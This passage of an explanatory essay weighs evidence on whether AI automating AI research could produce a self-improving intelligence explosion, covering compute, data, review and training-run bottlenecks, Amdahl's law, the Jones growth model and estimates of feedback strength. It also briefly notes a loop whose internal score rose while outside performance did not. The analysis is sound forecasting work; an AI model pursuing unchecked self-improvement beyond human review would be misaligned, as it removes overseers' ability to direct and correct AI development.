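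The comparison with AutoML is limited because AutoML typically searched a set of options that people had laid out beforehand, whereas an agent can read a paper and write a program that nobody had listed. Lambert himself expects language models to do more than AutoML did, though not enough to replace top researchers soon. His better point is that a real model has to be good at many things at once, so an agent that improves one score can easily make the model worse in ways the score does not measure.

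LeCun and Marcus have been more specific about what is missing. In the years up to 2025, LeCun called for systems that learn how the world works, largely from video, and predict the consequences of actions in abstract form instead of predicting the next word. Marcus argued for hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* likewise holds that self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system builds explicit models such as programs or equations.

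Labs have already added some of what Marcus asked for. AlphaEvolve combines a language model with a conventional program that evaluates its proposals, and other systems use proof checkers. If language models can use the symbolic tools they need, their reliance on those tools is no obstacle to self-improvement. LeCun's proposal would require a different way of training, but it is unclear whether a system must understand the physical world to write better training software. Schmidhuber, who expects AI to overcome the existing barriers, thinks the real leap will begin when AI can act in the physical world and build more robots.

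Anthropic replied to this kind of objection in *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that paradigm-changing ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Its examples of such ideas were the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each input. Anthropic borrowed Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argued that AI is automating the perspiration.

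The history of both examples supports this view. Researchers described mixtures of experts in 1991, and the attention mechanism that the Transformer is built on dates from 2014, three years before the Transformer. Much of the achievement was finding out which existing ideas worked at scale, which takes many experiments of the kind agents can increasingly run. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, goes further. He told Schlak that solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refinement. He gives self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. His start-up, which is trying to build it, has raised more than $650 million.

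But Anthropic's reply shows only that progress can speed up between paradigms. If AI exhausts the current approach in one year instead of four, the field needs the next idea three years earlier. Anthropic acknowledged that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current methods can produce the judgement to choose problems, and that getting past a stall might require a new architecture.

An improvement loop may also discard a new paradigm it has found. A new approach often does worse at first than one that researchers have tuned for years. Neural networks, for example, trailed other methods on many tasks until about 2012, and a loop that kept only immediate improvements would have dropped them. Chen, Wang and Qu call a related problem "frame lock-in", in which a loop works properly but keeps pursuing a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

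They also describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that avoided part of this problem. It spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement and placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. During the run, it detected that its internal score was rising while outside performance was not, and it changed its search in response. This is impressive, but people had set the objective and decided what the system could change.

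A convincing counterexample to the sceptics would be an AI system that found an architecture or training method absent from the literature without anyone choosing the direction. The method would have to beat a well-tuned alternative given the same computing power, and do so again in much larger models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists useful checks for such claims: comparing the self-improvement loop with ordinary search on the same budget, trying it with shuffled feedback, running the whole loop more than once, and measuring the result on tasks not used to select it. The nearest candidate in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey is POISE, a system that discovers new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. It would count if its algorithms passed these tests and proved important at frontier scale.

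Anthropic's view would be hard to defend if labs automated nearly all incremental research and progress still stalled until people came up with a new architecture. Outsiders might not know for some time whether this had happened, because they see only what the labs choose to publish.

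## Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

AI can make one part of a job much faster and leave the rest as slow as before. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, gives the speed-up for the whole job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, and *S* is the overall speed-up. The results can be surprisingly small:

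- If half of the work becomes eight times as fast (*p* = 0.5, *s* = 8), the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast.
- If 80% of the work becomes eight times as fast (*p* = 0.8, *s* = 8), the whole job becomes 3.3 times as fast.
- If 80% of the work takes no time at all (*p* = 0.8, *s* unlimited), the whole job becomes 5 times as fast.

In the second case, a ten-hour job shrinks to three hours, two of which go to work that AI does not help with. Even an infinitely fast coding agent could save only one more hour. A lab that has already automated most of its coding may therefore gain little from automating the rest.

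### When the mix of work changes

The law assumes that a job consists of fixed tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers can get around this limit by changing how they work. If code is quick to write, they might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one looks best.

In the first case above, a researcher who keeps to the old mix of tasks gets 1.8 times as much done. Kwa's basic estimate is that one who still spends half the day on code gets 2.83 times as much done, if the extra code is comparable to the old.

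Anthropic's figures suggest that its researchers can, to some extent, substitute coding for other work. Kwa calculated that if the two were very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, the eightfold rise in code would require researchers to write code about 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time on it. He considers this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. The conclusion is weaker if much of the new code is padding.

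The share of work that AI accelerates can also grow. If that share is *p*, a lab's overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the AI is. The limit is 5 times when AI accelerates 80% of the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. In the model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology makes AI research labour cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. A reader of Lambert's essay in Interconnects asked whether the friction he describes is fixed "or just today's bottleneck", and the answer probably differs for each bottleneck.

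### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas largely by training models, which takes chips as well as labour. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day, but the experiment then runs for a week, the researcher has not gained much.

Greenblatt's model of this assumes that software progress, meaning better algorithms rather than bigger training runs, is proportional to

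labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula, Kwa's basic estimate of a 2.83-fold uplift makes software progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. An uplift of 1.5 to 2.5, the range that seemed reasonable for Anthropic in mid-2026, makes software progress 1.25 to 1.65 times as fast.

Overall progress speeds up even less, because part of it comes from larger training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what it would take to double overall progress. If software had supplied half of the progress before, it would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra used a range of two to three times. She then assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the required uplift in labour is the square of that number, or roughly four to nine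 times. She thought the uplift might now have to be about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In these formulas, enough labour can always make up for a fixed supply of chips. That may be too generous. If the two are stronger complements, progress approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers a lab runs. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, gives the ceilings in terms of a parameter ρ, which is equal to 1 − 1/σ:

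| ρ | σ | Maximum speed of software progress, with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law with *p* = 0.5. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy imply a ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. That range is too wide to be of much use, because a ceiling of 2 would make an intelligence explosion without more chips impossible, while a ceiling of 100 would leave room for enormous changes.

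The ceilings also depend on each input's initial weight, and the table assumes equal weights. If labour had a weight of 70% instead, the ceiling for ρ = −0.5 would be 11 rather than 4. So sceptics need evidence about AI research in particular.

### Whether research labour can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used labs' own choices to test whether computing power can substitute for researchers' labour. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. Labs should have responded by using far more of it per researcher if it is a good substitute for labour, and should have kept the ratio the same if the two are strict complements.

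Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and tried two models. In the first, research depends on the raw amount of computing power. The estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, labs would use about six times as much computing per researcher. On that estimate, labour and chips would be good substitutes, so a lack of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

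In the second model, research depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models. The estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements, so additional researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more large experiments. The two models give different results because the price of a given amount of computing fell, while the largest models grew so much that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

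We cannot tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each lab's research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumption probably pushes the estimate towards zero, because it makes research computing rise in step with training computing regardless of prices. Their estimate of near-perfect complements is therefore weak evidence for the sceptics, and the other estimate is not strong evidence against them.

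Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments do have to grow in proportion, but it is unclear whether they do.

Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that researchers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances of the past, and that small versions could not simply be scaled up. If that remains true, large numbers of agents running small experiments would tend to miss the most valuable ideas or be unable to recognise them.

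But small experiments can also become more informative. If a lab can reliably predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth as large, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this advantage does not affect the conclusion if it stays constant. It would matter if AI systems doing research increasingly outperformed people at such predictions, but nobody has shown that they do.

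### The length of training runs

Even with plenty of chips, a lab has to wait for a model to finish training before using it to build the next one. Suppose a new generation takes six months, four for research and two for training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a generation still takes 2.4 months, so the cycle is only 2.5 times as fast.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". It shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date, as in the most extreme forecasts, only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. Slower forms of acceleration do not require this.

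Labs could shorten training runs by using more chips at once or more efficient algorithms. They can also improve a model with further training, or improve the software around it, without retraining the model from scratch. So training time is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within days, but not to doubt several large improvements within a year.

### Data

A lack of data could also hold back self-improvement, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues. AI progress has relied on rapid growth in training data, and agents may need examples of kinds of work that nobody has recorded. In the discussion under Lambert's essay, one reply called models "quite awful" at creating new data, although good at making the most of existing data.

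Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It replies that better software lets a model reach the same ability with less data. If AI working inside a data centre found a learning method that needed far fewer examples, the method would very likely also work for tasks outside the data centre. The essay still predicts that a shortage of data would slow an explosion down.

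The reply is strongest if past software progress came from better algorithms. If much of it came from better data that people had collected or paid for, the same trend may not continue when AI does the research alone. Researchers have not separated the two effects well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring how much of the progress came from data.

### Human review

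Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and review Claude's instead. If they cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit the speed of the whole process.

The obvious remedy is to have AI review the code too. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before the company merges them. Anthropic estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had all got past the company's existing checks, so catching a third is impressive. But the estimate does not show that people can stop reviewing, because it leaves out the bugs that people catch and Claude would miss.

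Code is also easier to review than research. An automated reviewer can help find a programming error, but somebody still has to decide whether an experiment answered the right question. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations show how much expert attention that decision can take. Review will therefore probably remain a bottleneck for longer in research than in programming, unless models become much better at judging research.

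### How many tasks a researcher can set

Lambert says that moving from writing code by hand to using one agent is a massive gain for a researcher, and that using three or four brings another large one. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40 agents a day, but "not many" could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day.

Agents can divide their own work into smaller tasks, so a person does not have to write every instruction. Lambert expects diminishing returns from adding agents even when AI models manage them, partly because similar models try similar things. Economists often represent this duplication of effort with an exponent λ on research effort. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many equally good agents make progress only ten times as fast.

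Cotra distinguishes a tenfold uplift from a team ten times as large. She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that each researcher would get ten days of thinking, reading and coding into every calendar day, which is worth much more than nine additional colleagues. Counts of running agents, such as OpenAI's, measure something closer to an increase in team size.

Another reader of Lambert's essay pointed out that agents can work in large numbers with little friction where results are easy to check. That seems right for jobs such as making training code faster, but it is less clear how much of AI research consists of such jobs. This uncertainty limits both Lambert's objection and the reply to it.

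### Who gets the chips

At a frontier lab, teams compete for computing power, and research leaders decide which projects get it. Lambert argues in Interconnects that better models will not remove this friction. Many of the improvements AI makes today cost less than $1 million a day to run, but he doubts that a company would let AI systems spend billions of dollars on experiments without people making decisions along the way.

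Lambert himself does not consider internal politics a substantial friction. Budget meetings may delay a project by weeks, but they need not slow every experiment in it. Leaders can also give AI systems more authority if the systems' choices turn out well. Internal politics is a better reason to doubt that AI development will run without people than to doubt that it will become much faster.

Money may be a harder constraint. Krier points out in Technologik that frontier training would still require enormous amounts of capital and computing power even if AI did most of the development. Investors have funded losses so far, but eventually the models have to earn enough to justify the cost. Anthropic also lists chip production, electricity grid expansion and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits on progress, and AI coding agents cannot do much about any of these quickly.

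### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert combines several of these bottlenecks in what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to building better AI but friction absorbs more and more of the gain. He expects this friction to keep AI from meeting any of his three conditions for recursive self-improvement: a closed loop, bigger gains with each new model and no loss of efficiency. Faster coding and better infrastructure, for example, raise the rate of experiments, but do not necessarily raise it again with every new model.

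He also thinks that building a leading model is becoming more complex. In his experience, more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. So an agent that quickly makes the first large gains has done much less of the work than its score suggests.

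The condition about efficiency is stricter than it needs to be. A loop can waste effort and still speed up, as long as each round gains more than it loses to friction. If a constant half of all agent work were redundant, a lab could still accelerate. Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress requires the losses to grow as fast as the gains. He gives good reasons to expect them to grow, but no measurement of how fast, so the forecast is a judgement based on his experience of training models.

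### How agents could loosen the limits

More labour can help labs get more research out of scarce chips. A researcher with more time can design an experiment more carefully, try it first at a small scale or cancel it when early results are poor. Agents already do some of this well. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human experts to reach the same scores. Better code also gets more out of each chip, and Lambert agrees that AI is helping labs do this.

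Efficiency savings work like additional computing power, so treating labour and chips as strictly separate is too pessimistic. But these savings are easiest to find in tasks with a clear score, and some are one-off gains. An agent can make a training run twice as efficient without knowing which run would lead to a better kind of model.

METR's investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 provides more direct evidence. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding deserves considerable weight because METR saw internal data that no outside sceptic has seen. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration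 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether METR tested the right bottlenecks, or how close any of them was to becoming a limit.

Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) concluded that the strongest bottleneck theories are wrong, because labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without computing power holding it back. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of chips will matter later. Tadepalli (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026) questions how much of the acceleration came from labour. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that this would leave AI responsible for less than half of the acceleration. If so,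 the faster progress does not show what additional labour can do with a fixed supply of chips.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes a direct test of this, in which a lab would give similar research teams randomly chosen budgets of computing power. If teams with plenty of AI help but few chips kept up with the others, the argument from scarce computing power would be much weaker. If they fell far behind, faster coding would be worth much less than the labs' figures suggest.

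## Whether the gains would compound

Even if AI makes research faster, the gains compound only if each better AI model speeds research up by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Economists have a simple model of these two effects, and forecasters on both sides of the debate use versions of it.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones devised the original in 1995 to describe technological growth in general. Applied to AI, it relates two quantities. *A* is the quality of a lab's software, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power the lab needs to reach a given ability. *R* is research effort. The model is

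growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. λ again describes the returns to effort, so if it is 0.5, four times the effort makes progress only twice as fast. β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the pace that a given effort can achieve.

Human researchers do not multiply when software improves. AI researchers can, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If AI does all the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the model becomes

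growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, so the returns parameter is *r* = λ/β. If β is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes six months, the model gives these results:

| λ | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 37 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
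| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 20 months |

With λ at 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its research effort each time *A* doubles to keep its old pace, but the effort only doubles. With λ at 1.5, the effort needs to rise only 1.6-fold, so doubling it is more than enough.

In the last row, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that their total never exceeds about 20 months. If the model were literally true, software would become infinitely good by then. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this. Forecasters who use the model expect it to stop fitting before that point, but think it may fit well over a large range of abilities. If it held for only ten doublings, software would still improve about a thousandfold within 20 months, and few people would be reassured that the model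 failed later.

Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, which makes 1.5 look high. But a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 gives the same sequence of doublings. Ord also points out that the model covers only the number of AI researchers. A lab could make its AI researchers more intelligent as well, so in this respect the model gives something like a lower bound. (Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β.)

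### What a limit on chips does to r

The table assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does. But research also takes computing power for experiments, and better AI researchers do not bring more chips with them. Let *q* be the percentage by which *R* rises when *A* rises by 1%. The parameter that decides the outcome is then

r = (λ/β) × q

In the table, *q* is 1. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in research and computing power 0.45, as in Greenblatt's model, and the supply of chips is fixed, *q* is 0.55. An *r* of 1.5 then falls to about 0.8. Successive doublings take 6, 6.8 and 7.6 months, so progress slows.

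If labour and chips are stronger complements than this, *q* keeps falling as AI researchers multiply. In that case, *r* could start above 1 and later drop below it, producing a burst of acceleration that fades.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software could be enough for an explosion without better chips, because sceptics often object that AI could not improve hardware quickly enough. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the same loop, assuming that AI labour rises in proportion to software quality while computing power for experiments stays constant.

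AI labs keep buying chips, partly with revenue from better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, adds this economic loop to the model. In their version, acceleration can sustain itself if *r* plus the contribution of the economic channels exceeds 1. An *r* of 0.7 would be enough if revenue from better models paid for enough chips and data to contribute more than 0.3. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop and leave it out of their main estimate. Showing that *r* is a little below 1 would therefore rule out a software-only explosion, but not a slower acceleration that also depends on building data centres.

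### How quickly ideas get harder to find

There is good evidence that β is above zero in most fields. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still accelerate if effort grows fast enough. Writing, printing and digital networks helped in the past by letting more people work in parallel without repeating others' work.

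For AI, the ratio λ/β can be estimated from past growth. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps rising, the extra effort must be exactly cancelling the extra difficulty. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has tripled every year, because staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also assume that software efficiency has tripled every year, so λ/β equals 1.

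That is right on the boundary, and other estimates of software progress fall on both sides of it. The table below uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and their assumption that effort triples each year. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.

| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
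| Pretraining, frontier-scale models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All methods together | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All methods together, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

If AI did all the research with a fixed supply of chips and *q* at 0.55, *r* would range from 0.2 to about 1.15, depending on the estimate used. Only the highest estimate gives an explosion. This favours the sceptics, but the estimates differ so much that it is hard to be confident. The highest is also the most recent, and it covers the later stages of training, where labs have made much of their recent progress.

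The estimates may also credit algorithms with progress that came from better data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a study that compared public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than architecture did. Patel does not think this weakens the case for self-improvement, because most of the gain came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which is ordinary work for machine-learning researchers. His argument is good for pretraining data but less convincing for records of specialised work that labs have to buy from experts.

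### Allen, Chollet and Newman

Critics made similar arguments long before anyone had estimates to put into the model. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen described a "complexity brake": each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, still expects this brake to strongly counteract AI's rapid gains on narrow tasks.

Allen's complexity brake describes the same effect as β. He was probably right that β is above zero, but that alone does not prevent an explosion, which also depends on how much research effort grows in response to each advance. His argument also concerned the scientific understanding of intelligence, and labs have built much better language models without a theory of how those models think.

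François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems already exist and do not improve explosively. One example is science, whose discoveries give scientists better tools. In his view, science progresses at a roughly steady rate while consuming exponentially more resources. He concluded that bottlenecks and diminishing returns limit such systems to linear or S-shaped improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the history of world GDP contradicts this.

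GDP has grown exponentially, so Chollet's claim is too strong as a general law. But the number of researchers has also grown enormously, and the standard model predicts steady growth from rapidly growing effort when *r* is below 1. Neither the history of science nor modern GDP shows what would happen if better technology automatically produced more researchers.

Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who studied population and economic growth over the last million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop weakened once richer societies began to have fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore it, since a lab with enough chips can copy them at will. This is the best reply to arguments from modern science, although it assumes that the chips are available.

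Steve Newman, a software engineer, made the most detailed of the older arguments in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). He imagined a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so the investment takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. This is a positive feedback loop, but the savings are far too small to fund accelerating improvement. Newman also gave the examples of teachers who train other teachers and chips that run the software used to design better chips. Neither loop has led to runaway growth.

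Newman then estimated that automating half the tasks in AI research would be roughly like doubling the staff, automating 90% would be like having ten times as many people, and automating everything might be like having a hundred times as many. He still thought it possible that progress would only double for several years, or that AI would only keep the existing pace going for longer. In the standard model with λ at 0.5, a hundredfold workforce makes progress ten times as fast at first, so his lower figure of a doubling holds only if scarce chips, exhausted data and harder problems cancel most of that gain.

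One reader commented on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that Davidson's model of AI takeoff supported the opposite conclusion. As that reader interpreted the model, going from AI that can do all the research to superintelligence would probably take weeks, and very likely less than a year. Both the post and the model relied on assumptions about the same few quantities, and in 2023 neither had much data on them.

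Newman also listed signs that would change his mind. One was AI moving from routine coding to higher-level work such as optimising training algorithms. This has happened, but he considered it necessary for a takeoff, not sufficient. Another was progress that no longer depended on exponential growth in spending. This has not happened, since staff numbers have been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips even faster.

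### How strong the loop is now

AI does only part of the research today, so *q* is lower than it would be with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's current strength in two steps.

They first looked at how better software affects ability, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With λ/β at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

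The actual gain per point seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that progress was not yet self-sustaining, even generously assuming that the fourfold figure was right.

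The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year while effort grows only threefold, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% per point, and a 9% gain would exceed it. A more realistic uplift of 2.5 gives a gain of about 6% per point, which is still below the threshold.

An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point changed. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all of a 2.5-fold uplift had come in the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 12% per point rather than 6%. The loop could therefore be much stronger for the next model than it has been on average.

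In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose". They found several plausible reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's five to ten times

Naam says the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam credits for the chart that opens the argument, imply that it would have to be about 1.8 times stronger (15% divided by nearly 9%).

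Less generous assumptions easily produce a gap of that size. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labour is only one input to research, so a given uplift in people's work raises total research effort by less. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be under different assumptions, with λ/β at 1:

| Uplift from AI since early 2025 | If labour were the only input | If labour has a weight of 0.55 |
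|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 times | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 times | 6.1 | 11 |

If uplift at Anthropic in mid-2026 was between 1.5 and 2.5, which seemed a reasonable range, and labour has the weight Greenblatt gives it, the loop has to become roughly 5 to 11 times stronger. This is very close to Naam's range, so Naam's range is a fair reading of the present evidence if λ/β is about 1. If λ/β is 2.1, all the numbers in the table fall by half.

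Naam supports the estimate with data from inside the labs. In the essay, Naam argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive activity figures, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that labs may need better AI just to maintain it. In a later essay, Naam cites OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own research tasks, where models complete much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark trend would suggest. If models help less with real research than their scores imply, each point on an index adds less to self-improvement.

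But measuring today's loop does not show how strong it will be once AI can do the whole job. People now do the tasks that AI cannot, and better software does not increase the number of people. The right-hand column implies that *q* is between 0.1 and 0.2 for an uplift of 1.5 to 2.5. If AI took over the remaining tasks as well, *q* could jump to 0.55. The loop would then be several times stronger, even if ideas ran out just as fast. At a λ/β of 1 it would still fall short of an explosion, but by a factor of less than 2. So Naam's estimate is strong evidence that no explosion was under way in 2026, but much weaker evidence about what full automation would do.

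Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on Noahpinion, remained agnostic. He thought that Naam's case necessarily rested on many assumptions, and that AI in 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion.

### Whether these are the right axes

The unit on any such chart is open to dispute. Ord's example is chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a chart of the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent would show exponential improvement. Someone could similarly object that an ECI point is an arbitrary amount of ability, and that a loop that looks weak on one scale might look strong on another.

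This objection fails if it is only about the size of the unit. Ability appears twice in the calculation, as the result of better software and as the cause of faster research. If Epoch AI halved the size of a point, a doubling of software efficiency would add nine points instead of 4.5, but each point would add half as much to research productivity, so the two changes would cancel out.

More seriously, the index may measure the wrong abilities. It summarises benchmarks, but research also depends on judgement that benchmarks capture poorly. A model could gain five points without becoming any more useful to a researcher, or gain one point and become able to run experiments alone. Either way, the average gain per point would be a poor predictor of how useful the next model will be.

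Time horizons have a similar weakness. Ord notes that an infinite METR horizon would mean only that a model can do the benchmark's kind of task at any length with perfect reliability. The model might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Naam's data on horizons inside the labs help show how much work AI can take over, but they do not measure the strength of the feedback loop.

Software progress is measured by how much less computing power is needed to reach the same ability. This measure has its own problem, because some algorithmic advances help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to take advantage of them. A lab that automated research but could not enlarge its training runs would then stall, even if its past record implied a high λ/β.

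Ord concludes more generally that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, the measure would never approach infinity at any fixed date. Growth that looks slow now could also speed up later. A loop strength above 1 is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is decisive, especially when measurements are rough and the value is close to 1.

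### Growth spurts and narrow gains

The loop could also become strong enough for gains to compound, then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power, reducing the improvable part's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Other improvements have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

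These limits suggest that AI's later contributions could be smaller than its early ones would lead us to expect. Agents are best at work that can be checked quickly and easily, such as making code run faster, and some of that work has the least room for improvement. New architectures offer more room, but take much longer to test.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to "narrow" abilities. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms, and use that skill to improve them further, without becoming much better at jobs whose results are hard to score. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

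Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, disagrees. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, but both proved useful far more widely. Patel expects AI that is disproportionately good at machine-learning research to make similarly general discoveries, and to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. AI research also has hard-to-fake measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game.

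Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work. Her objection is fair for the video-game test, since a lab could train a model to be good at new games and little else. It is weaker for prediction of unseen text, a measure labs have used successfully for years. Patel's claim that algorithms are general fits the historical record, but past algorithms became useful for other tasks partly because people collected data and built training environments for those tasks, and AI would have to automate that work too.

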